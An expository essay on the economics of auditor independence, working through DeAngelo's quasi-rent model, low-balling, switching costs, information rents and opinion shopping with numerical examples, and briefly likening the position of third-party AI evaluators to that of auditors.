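# How an Incumbent Auditor's Future Rents Create Dependence on the Client

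## Audits paid for by the client, and the meaning of a quasi-rent

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued on economic grounds that this arrangement can make an auditor depend on its client. An incumbent auditor, which did the last audit and hopes to do the next, already knows the client and can do the work more cheaply than a newcomer. It can therefore charge more than next year's audit will cost it, and the client can threaten to take that income away. Organisations that test AI models for the companies that build them may face a similar threat.

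### What an audit is for

Managers know more about a company than its lenders and investors do, and they have reasons to make it look better than it is. Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997), in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, trace the demand for audits to this gap. Investors who cannot trust the figures ask for a higher return, so even an honest manager may gain by paying someone credible to check the books. They wrote for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US profession's own body, but the historical evidence supports them on this point. They report that 94 percent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange issued audited accounts before federal law required it. An auditor is useful in this role only if its interests differ from the manager's. A manager will almost always prefer to report income of $2 billion over $1 billion, while the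 auditor should care only which figure is right.

Auditors cannot check every transaction, so they test samples of the client's records and look for outside evidence on the items that matter most. In 1939 the US profession began to require auditors to confirm debts directly with the client's customers and to watch stock being counted. This followed a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins in which about $19 million of some $87 million in reported assets did not exist, according to the *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) of the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities. An auditor who knows the business and its records can do this kind of testing faster. The Commission objected to compulsory changes of auditor partly because each new firm would have to learn the business and its records again.

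Congress passed acts in 1933 and 1934 that required independent audits of companies selling securities to the public. The *Staff Report on Auditor Independence* (1994), published by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recounts that Congress briefly considered a corps of government auditors. At the 1933 hearings, a senator asked the head of the New York accountants' society who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," he replied. Congress left the work to private firms, and the SEC came to rely on them heavily. In 1984 the US Supreme Court described the auditor as a "public watchdog" that owes its ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. By the early 1990s, more than 13,000 public companies were filing audited accounts each year. SEC staff reviewed the statements of about 3,000 in 1992, but they checked only the documents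 and did not test the balances behind them.

### The opinions an auditor can give

The auditor gives an opinion in a short public report attached to the accounts. A clean, or unqualified, opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. An auditor who gives a qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for some stated matter. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are not fairly presented. An auditor who could not gather enough evidence may disclaim any opinion.

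An auditor issues a going-concern report when it has substantial doubt that the company will still be in business a year later, even if it accepts the company's figures. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, counted these reports among 6,747 US companies with large auditors in fiscal 1996. About 3.8 percent of the companies received one, and the share was 9.2 percent among the 2,439 that had losses or negative cash flow from operations.

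The SEC does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion or a qualification over accounting principles, as Reynolds and Francis also note. A US public company therefore has to resolve any dispute over the figures before it files its accounts. The client may correct them, the auditor may give way, or the client may find another auditor who agrees with it. Readers see a clean opinion in each case, so it is hard to tell from the opinions how often auditors give way. Researchers have studied going-concern reports so much partly because readers can still see them.

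Here, a compromised opinion is an audit report that is more favourable to the client than the auditor's evidence supports. For example, the auditor might give a clean opinion on accounts it knows to be materially wrong, or omit a going-concern warning despite a doubt that required one.

### Who hires, who pays and who can dismiss

In the 1970s a company's controller or treasurer usually arranged the audit with the partner in charge, and the board sometimes ratified the arrangements. The AICPA's Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, chaired by Manuel Cohen and usually called the Cohen Commission, argued that a clean opinion has little direct value to a competent and honest financial manager. It satisfies a requirement, and the manager will sensibly try to buy it at a low price. But the audit also checks the manager's own work, so the manager is badly placed to decide how much quality to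 give up for a lower fee.

One proposal at the time was to pay auditors from a common pool, funded by charges on all audited companies or by a tax on securities trades. The Cohen Commission thought the real issue was management's ability to threaten a change of auditor. It argued that payment by the company creates no problem if independent directors choose and retain the auditor, and that a pool brings no improvement if management is free to change auditors. This seems right so long as the auditor's income still depends on keeping the client, whoever pays the fee. US rules have since moved the power of appointment away from managers. The SEC's proposal for listed companies, which FindLaw's *SEC Proposes Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers* summarises, made a committee of the board directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor,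 though the money still comes from the company.

### Rent and quasi-rent

How much a threat of dismissal matters to an auditor depends on what the auditor would lose. The fee overstates that loss, because an auditor that loses a client also avoids the cost of serving it. Economists call this an avoidable cost. It includes the staff hours for next year's audit, but not the hours that staff spent last year learning the client's systems. Those are a sunk cost, because the money is gone whether the auditor stays or leaves.

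The income at stake may arrive over several years, so the auditor also needs to convert each payment to its present value before adding them up. The present value of a future payment is the amount that would be worth the same today. At a yearly interest rate of 10 percent, $110 due in a year has a present value of $100. In general, a payment X due in t years has a present value of X/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly interest rate.

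In economics, rent is income above what it would have taken to get someone to commit a resource. A quasi-rent is income above what it takes to keep the resource in use once committed, so an income can be entirely quasi-rent and contain no rent.

Suppose a manufacturer buys a machine for $2,100 to make a part that only one customer uses. The machine lasts two years and has no scrap value. The customer pays $1,710 at the end of each year and running the machine costs $500, so the owner receives $1,210 a year above avoidable cost. At 10 percent interest the present value of that income is

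1,210/1.10 + 1,210/1.10² = 1,100 + 1,000 = 2,100,

which is exactly the price of the machine. The quasi-rent is $1,210 a year and the rent is zero: the owner recovers the investment with ordinary interest and nothing more. If the customer paid $2,000 a year instead, the quasi-rent would be $1,500, of which $290 would be rent.

Now suppose that, once the machine is in place, the customer cuts its payment from $1,710 to $600 a year. The owner will keep running the machine, because $600 still exceeds the running cost of $500 and no one else wants the part. The customer has taken $1,110 a year from an owner who was never making more than a normal return. If a second customer would have paid $1,000 a year to use the machine, the first could have cut its payment only to about that level, taking at most $710.

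Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian built a theory on this situation in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), using a printing press as their example. They called the part of a quasi-rent that one trading partner can seize "appropriable", and measured it as the difference between what the asset earns with that partner and what the next-best user would pay. They wanted to explain why firms sometimes buy their suppliers instead of contracting with them. As an asset becomes more specialised, a partner can seize more after the investment is made, so common ownership becomes more attractive. This solution is unavailable in auditing, because an auditor owned by its client would not be independent.

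DeAngelo applied the idea to audits. The auditor's knowledge of a particular client takes the place of the machine, because it costs money to acquire and is worth much less anywhere else. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, describe the resulting income as a client-specific quasi-rent. In their summary of her argument, an auditor that unexpectedly loses the client early may earn less than a normal return on the whole relationship. A large margin on a later year's audit therefore shows that the auditor would lose income if the client left, but not that it is making an unusual profit.

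### Independence as a probability

Accountants had long treated independence as a matter of character. John Carey, for many years the AICPA's chief staff officer, called it "a state of mind" in 1947, in a passage the SEC staff quote. He meant that the accountant would tell the truth as he saw it and let no influence sway him. Regulators added rules on things they could check, such as whether an auditor owned shares in the client, and asked auditors to be independent in appearance as well as in fact.

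DeAngelo's definition is narrower and easier to reason with. An auditor's independence is the probability that it will report a breach in the client's accounts, given that it has discovered one. The definition fits inside her wider measure of audit quality, which Simunic and Stein quote from her second paper of 1981: the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both discover a breach and report it. Written out,

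audit quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery),

and independence is the last term. An auditor that would find 80 percent of breaches and report 90 percent of those it found would have a quality of 0.72.

This definition has the advantage of separating independence from competence. An auditor that misses a fraud through inexperience has failed at discovery but may still be fully independent. Long acquaintance with a client could plausibly make discovery more likely and reporting less likely, a trade-off that a single judgement of whether the auditor is "good" would hide. The definition also makes independence a matter of degree, which suits a system in which the client hires and pays the auditor. Reynolds and Francis report the Cohen Commission's view that this arrangement makes complete independence practically impossible.

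Outsiders can rarely measure the probability, because they would need to know which breaches the auditor discovered, including those it did not report. Most empirical work therefore has to rely on indirect signs.

### The dispute over cheap first audits

The argument about quasi-rents grew out of a dispute over prices. Congress scrutinized the US accounting profession in the mid-1970s after corporate failures and the disclosure of illegal payments. One complaint concerned low-balling, which means setting the first year's fee below that year's cost to win a client. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, cite a 1977 US Senate report as an early expression of concern and describe two fears that legislators and regulators have held since. A new auditor on a low fee might skimp on the work, or it might go easy on the client to stay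 long enough to recover its losses. DeAngelo's definition treats only the leniency as a failure of independence, since skimping instead lowers the chance of discovering a problem.

The Cohen Commission took up the second fear in its 1978 report. It generally opposed regulating how audit firms set their prices but made an exception here, even though it had been unable to complete its research on pricing and had only allegations to go on. (Whether first-year fees are low is still in dispute.) AICPA ethics rules already treated an auditor as lacking independence if the client still owed it the previous year's fee, because a creditor has an interest in the client's financial success. The Commission argued that an auditor that expects later fees to make up for early losses "represents the same threat to independence", and it asked the AICPA's ethics division to consider the problem.

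The rule on unpaid fees survives in some form in the SEC staff guidance *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, which treats large, long-overdue fees as a possible reason to question an auditor's independence. But the analogy between unpaid fees and future fees is weaker than the Commission supposed. An auditor can still claim an unpaid fee after being dismissed, so collecting it depends on the client's solvency. Dismissal ends any hope of charging fees in later years, which makes the auditor dependent on the client's goodwill, and that dependence may well be more dangerous.

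DeAngelo attributed the same concern about low first fees to the SEC. The SEC's *Report to Congress on the Accounting Profession and the Commission's Oversight Role* (1978) emphasized management's power over the auditor. The SEC thought the most obvious factor eroding independence, or at least its appearance, was that the auditor's continued employment depended largely on management, the group from which it had to be independent. In its view, the ultimate test was how much pressure management could apply and how well the auditor could withstand it. In June 1978 the SEC had also begun to require companies to disclose what other services they bought from their auditors. According to Barua and colleagues, the SEC objected in 2000 to the use of cheap audits as "loss leaders" for more lucrative consulting work.

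In *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981), DeAngelo replied that an auditor's reason to please the client comes from the quasi-rents it expects to earn as the incumbent in later years, not from the first-year loss, as the regulators had claimed. That loss is sunk by the time the auditor decides what to report, and the low first fee is only the result of auditors competing for the quasi-rents.

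## How start-up and switching costs create the incumbent's rent

DeAngelo's reply to the regulators rests on a pricing model with two one-off costs. A new auditor incurs a start-up cost, K, to learn about the client, and the client incurs a switching cost, S, when it changes auditors. Together, K and S determine how far the incumbent can raise its fee above its own costs.

### What the two costs consist of

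In *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets*, Chu, Simunic and colleagues restate the model and describe both costs. K covers learning the client's business, accounting and internal controls, assessing the honesty and ability of key staff, and judging where misstatements are likely. It includes only work that the incumbent need not repeat, so counting the stock every December is part of the ordinary yearly cost instead. S covers the time the client spends comparing bids and teaching a new team how the company works. Chu and colleagues knew of no study that had measured either cost directly. They argue that both rise with the size of the client and fall with the size of the new auditor's office, since a small office has few spare staff and would have to hire or reassign people to take on a large company.

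The UK Competition Commission gathered evidence on S while investigating the market for large companies' audits. In its working paper *Evidence on switching costs (and implications for barriers to entry)*, several finance directors report that holding a tender was fairly easy but educating the new auditor was time-consuming. One company's tender took up the time of 25 to 30 managers. The Commission also counted some risks as switching costs. A new auditor might make mistakes before it knew the company, or might take a less favourable view of some accounting treatment. If clients fear a stricter view, S depends partly on how lenient the incumbent has been.

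For many companies S may be small. The Commission surveyed 33 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, that had changed auditors in the previous five years. Most reported that the change had no material effect on their internal costs. BDO, an audit firm outside the four largest, thought people could overstate switching costs. Ernst & Young (EY), one of the four, advised its partners in an internal pricing guide to "highlight the internal time absorbed in a tender process" if a client proposed one. Doing so helps an incumbent because the fee it can charge depends on what the client believes S to be.

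### The pricing model

Suppose every auditor has the same yearly cost, A, for auditing a given client, and a new auditor spends an extra K in its first year. The client pays F1 for the first audit and F for each later one, and the yearly interest rate is r. The client pays the fee and the auditor incurs its costs at the start of each year, and the client needs an audit every year forever.

A payment of X a year for ever, beginning in one year's time, has a present value of X/r. At 10 percent, for example, $1,000 in the bank yields $100 a year indefinitely. The present value of an auditor's profit from a new client is therefore (F1 − A − K) for the first year plus (F − A)/r for all the later ones. If auditors compete hard for the client, they bid the first fee down until this profit is zero:

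(F1 − A − K) + (F − A)/r = 0.

After the first year the incumbent raises its fee as far as it can without losing the client. A client that leaves pays a rival's first fee, F1, and bears S. From the following year it pays F again, because the rival is now the incumbent. A client that stays pays F now and F later. Since the later payments are the same either way, the client is indifferent when

F = F1 + S.

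Replacing F1 with F − S in the zero-profit condition gives

(F − S − A − K) + (F − A)/r = 0,

(F − A)(1 + r)/r = K + S,

F = A + r(K + S)/(1 + r).

The margin F − A is the incumbent's yearly quasi-rent. At the start of year two the incumbent is about to receive the first of these margins and expects one every year after that, so together they are worth

Q = (F − A) + (F − A)/r = K + S.

Q is the value of incumbency. The auditor's first-year loss, A + K − F1, equals (K + S)/(1 + r), which is Q discounted by one year. The auditor therefore recovers its loss with ordinary interest and makes no unusual profit over the whole relationship.

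For example, if A = 100, K = 40 and S = 20, in thousands of dollars, and interest is 10 percent, the later fee is 100 + 0.1 × 60/1.1 = 105.45. The first fee is 20 less, at 85.45. A new auditor spends 140 in its first year and loses 54.55. After that it earns 5.45 a year above its costs, and at the start of year two those profits are worth 5.45 × 11 = 60. The yearly margin is only about 5 percent of the fee, but an auditor dismissed at the start of year two loses future profits worth more than half a year's fee.

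Changing K and S shows how the two costs affect the fees.

| K | S | First fee (F1) | Later fee (F) | First-year loss | Value of incumbency (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 85.45 | 105.45 | 54.55 | 60 |
| 40 | 0 | 103.64 | 103.64 | 36.36 | 40 |
| 0 | 20 | 81.82 | 101.82 | 18.18 | 20 |
| 60 | 0 | 105.45 | 105.45 | 54.55 | 60 |

A first-year discount is a poor measure of what an incumbent has to lose, because the later fee exceeds the first by exactly S, whatever K is. If S is zero, the fee never changes and there is no discount, but the auditor still loses 36.36 in year one and has 40 at stake afterwards. In the last row, the new auditor takes on all the work that the client would have done, so the discount of 20 disappears while Q stays at 60. EY told the Commission that it had sometimes absorbed initial costs to make a change cheaper for the client.

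Assuming that the audits go on for ever is convenient but not essential. If being the incumbent next year is worth Q′, a rival can afford to bid A + K − Q′/(1 + r) this year, because winning also brings it next year's incumbency. The incumbent can charge that bid plus S, which gives it a margin of K + S − Q′/(1 + r) this year. Adding Q′/(1 + r), the present value of next year's incumbency, makes its position worth K + S today. With only one audit left, the incumbent in the example would charge 160 and collect its 60 at once.

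Competition among rivals matters more. Chu and colleagues point out that in DeAngelo's model a lack of competition raises only the first fee, since the later fee depends on A and the costs of changing auditors. This holds only if the incumbent's potential replacements still bid down to zero profit later. If each rival instead requires a profit of M, switching becomes more expensive for the client, and the same algebra gives Q = K + S + M. Chu and colleagues expect that weak competition may let incumbents in practice earn extra rent every year.

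### Whether the start-up cost is real

The derivation takes K as given. Simunic and Stein objected that DeAngelo had assumed an auditor's costs fall as it gets to know a client, and that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve of this kind in auditing. The objection is serious because if K is close to zero, and S is as small as many companies told the Competition Commission it was, the value of incumbency nearly vanishes.

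Some evidence has appeared since. Deloitte told the Commission that understanding one client's systems and setting up teams around the world took about 10,000 hours in the first year of the audit and about 6,000 in the second. But this is one case, chosen by a firm that was warning against frequent changes of auditor. The Commission also found that, in their first year, new auditors in the FTSE 350 worked 24.3 percent more total hours than the auditors they replaced. The difference was 31.5 percent in the second year, 14.3 percent in the third and 8.2 percent in the fourth. Meanwhile, the median fee fell by 17 percent in the first year, according to the International Accounting Bulletin.

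These figures are evidence of a start-up cost, though not quite the one in the model. The sample shrinks from 19 companies in the first year to 5 in the fourth, so part of the pattern may reflect which companies remained. New auditors might also do more work for reasons unrelated to learning. If the figures are right, learning takes at least two years, and the value of incumbency would grow over that time, because an auditor that is still learning has a smaller advantage over a newcomer.

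Audit firms describe their business much as DeAngelo does. PricewaterhouseCoopers called its early investments in a client "effectively sunk costs" and told the Commission that it could recoup them only by keeping the appointment for at least a few years.

Simunic and Stein also cited a study of Australian audit fees that found no low-balling, but the model predicts a flat fee where S is zero. They thought, too, that the incentive created by the quasi-rents would weaken as the auditor recovered its initial discount, given that auditors kept their clients for about 20 years on average. In DeAngelo's model it does not weaken, because the incumbent can lose K + S at the start of every year, however much of that discount it has recovered. Their point would hold for an auditor that had to leave by a fixed date. Assessing their remaining doubt, that low-balling might not be the best strategy when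 costs are uncertain, requires a different model.

### Why a low first fee is a symptom

The example can be used to test the regulators' fear that auditors go easy on clients to recover first-year losses. Suppose the auditor in the example finds a material error at the end of year one. It has already lost 54.55, whatever it reports. If it reports the error and is dismissed, it also gives up future income worth 60.

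Now suppose the same auditor had won the client without a loss, charging a first fee of 140 because the previous auditor had collapsed and the client was desperate. If rivals will compete normally in later years, the auditor still has 60 at stake and the same reason to please the client, so whether it took a loss at the start makes no difference to its choice. Barua and colleagues make the same point, writing that the regulators' argument "is not grounded in rational economic behavior".

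*A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* (1994) reports on sixteen laboratory markets in which several sellers competed for several buyers over a number of periods. Sellers low-balled heavily, although prices mostly did not match the exact predictions. They misreported only when the extra future profit exceeded the extra cost of misreporting. This is consistent with the view that future income tempts sellers and past losses do not, but a laboratory market can test only the logic of the argument, not how audit firms behave.

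In practice, audit partners may find it harder to ignore past losses. Several told the Competition Commission that their recovery rates, roughly the share of normal charges that the fee covers, were poor in the first year and improved later. A partner whose colleagues judge an engagement by its whole record might feel pressure to recover early losses, even if the firm has no reason to. The regulators' worry would then have some basis, but because of how firms reward their partners, not because of the economics of the audit itself.

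### What a ban on low first fees would do

In the example, a ban on low-balling would increase the incumbent's rent, so low-balling is not the cause of the problem. According to Barua and colleagues, China's Ministry of Finance issued rules in 2010 to prevent first-year discounts. Suppose such a rule required every first fee to cover the first year's costs, so that F1 could not be below A + K. A client that left its auditor would then pay a rival 140 and bear 20 in switching costs itself. The incumbent could charge 160 every year instead of 105.45. Its quasi-rent would be 60 a year, and the value of incumbency would rise from 60 to 660.

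The ban has this effect because rivals' low bids had held the incumbent's fee down. An elevenfold increase is surely too much to expect in practice, because it requires that the rule bind every auditor forever and that auditors find no other way to compete, such as offering free extra work or promising low fees in later years. If auditors could commit to a single constant fee, competition would push it down to 103.64 and the value of incumbency would fall to K, or 40, because the incumbent could no longer charge the client more on account of its switching cost. EY told the Commission that it usually fixed its quoted fee for up to three years, which is a limited commitment of this kind. A regulator who wanted to reduce Q would do better to limit later fee increases than to raise first fees.

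*"Low-Balling" and Efficiency in a Two-Period Specialization Model of Auditing Competition* (Chan, 1999) reaches a similar result for fees from quite different assumptions. In its model, a ban on low-balling would work like a partial price-fixing agreement among audit firms, raising their fees and profits. But it would also lead the firms to choose their specialisms more efficiently, which would lower the total cost of auditing.

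### Specialised auditors and unequal costs

DeAngelo assumed that auditors differ only in which one is the incumbent. Theorists have done little to replace this assumption. Ye (2023), in *The Theory of Auditing Economics*, reviewed the mathematical models in the field and found few that explain auditor changes or the effect of competition on fees.

In Chan's model, each audit firm chooses a specialism and can serve clients close to it more cheaply than its competitors. Start-up costs strengthen that advantage. A firm has some market power over clients near its specialism and can charge them different prices. Low-balling occurs only in the part of the market where firms compete fiercely. A specialist may therefore lose a good deal if it is dismissed, even if it never offered a cheap first audit.

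In the earlier example, suppose the incumbent's yearly cost is still 100, but every rival's is 102. A saving of 2 a year, starting now, is worth 2 × 11 = 22, so Q, the value of incumbency, rises from 60 to 82. The additional 22 does not repay anything spent on this client, so it is rent in the strict sense unless the specialism itself was costly to acquire.

Gigler and Penno (1995), in *Imperfect Competition in Audit Markets and its Effect on the Demand*, showed that when the incumbent's rent comes from cost differences between audit firms, switching costs may reduce that rent and benefit the client.

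A small example with two firms and two yearly audits, ignoring interest and start-up costs, shows how this can happen. In year one, the audit costs either firm 100. In year two, it will cost one firm 100 and the other 130, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper firm. With no switching cost, the cheaper firm wins the second audit at 130 and earns 30. Each firm therefore expects to earn 15, the first audit sells at its cost of 100, and the client pays 230 in total.

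With a switching cost of 20, an incumbent that turns out to be cheaper can charge 150 and earn 50. If the rival is cheaper, it has to undercut the incumbent by 20, so it charges 110 and earns 10. On average, the incumbent can expect to earn 25 and the outsider 5. Because becoming the incumbent is worth 20 more, both firms cut their bids for the first audit by 20, to 80. Each firm's expected total profit falls from 15 to 5, and the client's expected cost falls to 220, including the cost of any switch.

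Yet the incumbent now has more to lose if the client dismisses it. Its total profit over the two years has fallen, but the quasi-rent it expects in year two has risen from 15 to 25. Low overall profit is therefore no evidence of independence, and Gigler and Penno's result does not mean that switching costs make an auditor less dependent on its client.

In Gigler and Penno's analysis, this kind of imperfect competition can also lead a client to spend too little on its own accounting systems, or to buy consulting from its auditor when a rival offers the identical service for less. Their explanation does not require the client to be paying for a favourable audit, though an outsider could easily suspect that it was.

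### An incumbent that knows more than its rivals

In DeAngelo's model everyone knows what the audit will cost, but in practice the incumbent has seen the client's records and its rivals have not. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) examines a tender with this difference in information. The incumbent knows whether the client's internal controls are good, which makes the audit cheap, or poor, which makes it expensive. A newcomer knows only how common each kind of client is. Both submit sealed bids and the client takes the lower one.

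Suppose that an easy client costs 100 to audit and a hard one 160, and that one client in four is hard. A newcomer that bid 130 for every client would lose money, even though the average cost across all clients is only 115. The incumbent would match the bid for an easy client and keep it (assuming that ties go to the incumbent), but would let a hard client go. The newcomer would therefore win only clients that cost it 160. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who knows less tends to win when winning is a mistake.

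To avoid being predictable, the newcomer has to vary its bid at random between 115 and 160, and it breaks even on average. The incumbent bids 160 for a hard client and varies its bid for an easy one. On an easy client its expected profit is the gap between the newcomer's average cost and the true cost, 115 − 100 = 15. Averaged over both kinds of client, the incumbent's information is worth

0.25 × 0.75 × (160 − 100) = 11.25

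per audit. The client expects to pay 126.25, compared with 115 if it barred the incumbent from bidding. This income exists even if K and S are both zero, because it depends only on what the incumbent knows.

The incumbent may also be able to audit a hard client at a lower cost than a newcomer, say 150 instead of 160. This does not raise the client's expected fee above 126.25. The incumbent still bids 160 and keeps the difference of 10 when it wins.

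Hard clients change auditors more often than easy ones in this model, 75 percent of the time against 37.5 percent with these numbers. Deng, Li and Zhou show in *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* that, as a result, clients that switch pay less on average and are more likely to receive a favourable report than clients that stay. In their model, both differences arise because the new auditor did not know how hard the client was, and auditors are more likely to miss errors at hard clients. Researchers who study auditor changes could mistake these differences for signs of opinion shopping, the search for an auditor that will agree with management.

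*Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* also argues informally that this information rent is less dangerous to independence than DeAngelo's quasi-rent. The client cannot tell whether its auditor is earning 15 or nothing, and it takes the lowest bid, so it cannot credibly threaten to take the income away to get a more favorable report. This seems right for a client that must accept the lowest bid. But the auditor of an easy client knows it has 15 at stake, and a client that is free to exclude the auditor from the tender can take that income away without knowing the amount.

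## When a client's threat to change auditors is credible

When a client changes auditors, the auditor loses the value of incumbency, but the client also bears its own switching cost, S. If carrying out the threat would hurt the client too, the auditor might reasonably ignore it.

The fee in DeAngelo's model resolves this puzzle because it leaves the client indifferent between staying and leaving. In the running example, where A is 100, K is 40 and S is 20, the client would pay 105.45 to stay, or 85.45 to a rival plus 20 in switching costs to leave. Even a slight hope of finding a friendlier auditor would then be enough reason for the client to leave, and the incumbent would lose 60.

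An incumbent could reduce its risk of being replaced by charging less. If it charged 95.45 this year, the client would lose 10 by leaving. Whether the threat is credible therefore depends on how the two sides settle the fee.

### Dividing the savings from staying together

The client and the incumbent jointly save K + S by staying together for another year. In DeAngelo's model, the incumbent captures the whole saving, but a client that bargains well might keep part of it.

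Let Q again be the value of incumbency, without assuming that it equals K + S. An incumbent that expects the same margin every year, starting now, earns F − A = rQ/(1 + r) a year. A rival that wins the client will be the incumbent next year, so competition pushes its first fee down to F1 = A + K − Q/(1 + r). By leaving, the client pays F1 + S instead of F, and its extra cost is

F1 + S − F = [A + K − Q/(1 + r)] + S − [A + rQ/(1 + r)] = K + S − Q.

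When a client dismisses its incumbent auditor, their losses always add up to K + S. If the incumbent captures a share θ of the saving, it loses θ(K + S) and the client loses (1 − θ)(K + S).

| Incumbent's share (θ) | First fee (F1) | Later fee (F) | Auditor's loss if dismissed (Q) | Client's loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140.00 | 100.00 | 0 | 60 |
| 25% | 126.36 | 101.36 | 15 | 45 |
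| 50% | 112.73 | 102.73 | 30 | 30 |
| 100% | 85.45 | 105.45 | 60 | 0 |

A larger share for the auditor weakens its independence, because the auditor has more to lose and dismissing it costs the client less. An auditor with little power to negotiate its fee is therefore better able to resist pressure over its opinion. With an equal split, the first fee is higher than the later one, so the client gets no opening discount. The auditor is still low-balling, because the first fee is below its first-year cost of 140.

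Suppose that the split is equal and that moving to a friendlier auditor would bring the client a benefit worth G. If G is 20, the threat is not credible, because leaving costs the client 30. If G is 45, the client would gain a net 15 by leaving. But the incumbent can report honestly and keep the client by cutting its fee by slightly more than 15, which still leaves it almost half of its rent if one negotiation settles the matter. Unless G exceeds 60, there is some fee cut that both sides would accept. An auditor can therefore lose at most Q by being honest, and may often lose less.

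The weakest point of this reasoning is that it treats the client as a single party. Suppose a finance director can choose the auditor and would earn a bonus of 2 from a favourable report. Changing auditors costs the company 30, but a director who owns 1 percent of the shares bears only 0.3 of that. The director would gain by dismissing the auditor, and a cut in the company's fee would do little to change the director's mind. A board committee whose members receive no such bonus would consider the full cost of 30. A manager's threat to change auditors may therefore be credible even when the same threat from the company as a whole would not be.

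### When incumbency endangers independence

A client has leverage over its auditor only if an honest report raises the probability of dismissal, however much the auditor has at stake. Let h be that increase. If h is zero, even an auditor with a rent of 60 has no financial reason to give in.

Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, argued that the value of incumbency endangers independence only under certain conditions, including that the disagreement over reporting lasts more than one period and that a successor would side with the client.

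To see why duration matters, suppose a software company wants to record some of its yearly development spending as an asset, which would raise its reported profit, but its auditor thinks the accounting rules forbid this. The treatment is worth 10 a year to the company, and leaving the auditor costs 30, as with an equal split. If the dispute concerns only the accounts the auditor has just reported on, dismissing the auditor comes too late to help. The successor will audit next year's accounts, where the question does not arise, so the company will have spent 30 and gained nothing.

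If the question will come up in each of the next three audits, starting now, a successor's agreement is worth 27.36 today, which is still less than the cost of leaving. With four audits, it is worth 34.87, which exceeds that cost and makes the threat credible. Disputes about recurring items, such as how fast to write off equipment, are therefore the most likely to put pressure on an auditor.

This condition depends on timing, though. A client that can dismiss its auditor before the auditor signs the report may profit from doing so over a single year's dispute. A one-off benefit of 40 would justify a cost of 30 if a successor could finish the work in time. A client that expects many disagreements might also rationally dismiss an auditor over a dispute it has already lost, to warn the next one.

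The successor's view matters just as much. If every competent auditor would reject the software company's treatment, the company would pay 30 and get the same answer. Suppose instead that a successor would accept it with probability p, and that the question will arise in four audits. The company gains by leaving if

p × 34.87 > 30,

or in other words if p is above about 86 percent. At DeAngelo's fee, where leaving costs nothing, any chance at all would be enough.

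A client is more likely to find an auditor that agrees with it if it asks other auditors for their views before it moves. If each rival is equally likely to agree or disagree, a company that picks one without asking can expect a benefit of only 17.43, so it stays. A company that first consults three rivals has a seven in eight chance of finding one that agrees, provided they form their views independently. It can then leave with a gain of 4.87. Being able to consult rivals makes the threat credible here, even though no auditor has become more lenient.

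Most distressed US companies in a large sample engaged in opinion shopping, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of the research. The research found that this benefited their managements but harmed auditor independence and investors. This suggests that Magee and Tseng's condition about the successor holds fairly often among companies in trouble, which also have the most to gain from a favourable opinion. The findings are weaker evidence about healthy companies.

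A client that successfully seeks a second opinion has not always obtained a compromised one. As Ye notes, it is often unclear whether an accounting estimate fairly represents a transaction, and some theoretical models show that opinion shopping need not lead to untruthful reports. In the example, the software company may be right and its first auditor too strict. But the first auditor faces the same loss either way, so the threat can still push it to sign a report it believes to be wrong.

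### How investors read reports and changes of auditor

A company usually wants a favourable opinion because of what investors will infer from it, but investors who know that clients put pressure on auditors will take that into account. Siew Hong Teoh models this problem in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches* (1992). The client weighs the cost of changing auditors against the cost of a qualified opinion, while investors draw conclusions from both the report and any change of auditor. In her model, reports can remain informative even though clients threaten to dismiss their auditors.

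A simpler example than Teoh's model shows why. Of 200 companies, 100 have good prospects and are worth 200 each, and 100 have poor prospects and are worth 100 each. Investors cannot tell them apart. Auditors' evidence about a company's prospects is correct 80 percent of the time. If auditors report honestly, they give clean opinions to 80 good companies and 20 poor ones, and qualified opinions to 20 good companies and 80 poor ones. Investors will pay 180 for a company with a clean opinion and 120 for one with a qualified opinion.

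Now suppose that auditors give way in a quarter of the cases in which they should qualify. Another 25 companies then get clean opinions, of which 5 are good and 20 are poor. That makes 125 companies with clean opinions, of which 85 are good, and investors who understand this will pay 168 for each. They will still pay 120 for a company with a qualified opinion. The threats have made clean opinions less informative, but a company with one still sells for 48 more.

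They have also reduced the reward for making threats, because the gap between the two prices has shrunk from 60 to 48. If auditors always gave way, a clean opinion would carry no information, every company would sell for 150, and clients would gain nothing by pressing their auditors. But these price adjustments limit the damage only if investors know roughly how often auditors give way, which published opinions rarely reveal. Investors who still believed that auditors were always honest would pay 180 for a company with a clean opinion when it was worth only 168.

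Investors can also draw inferences from a change of auditor. Suppose again that auditors report honestly, and consider the 100 companies with qualified opinions, of which 20 are good. Each company knows its own prospects. For a total cost of 32, it can switch to a second auditor whose evidence is also right 80 percent of the time, independently of the first auditor's. A good company has much more reason to switch than a bad one, because the second auditor will probably clear it.

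One stable outcome is that all 20 good companies leave, along with 20 of the 80 poor ones. Half of those that leave are good, so investors value them at 150 on average before the second opinion arrives. The price then goes to 180 if the opinion is clean and 120 if it is qualified. All the companies that stay are poor and sell for 100. A poor company that leaves can expect

0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 120 − 32 = 100,

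the same as if it had stayed, so poor companies have no reason to change their behaviour. A good company can expect 136 and strictly prefers to leave. In this outcome, news of the change raises a company's price from 120 to 150, and the dismissals are not attempts to get a false report.

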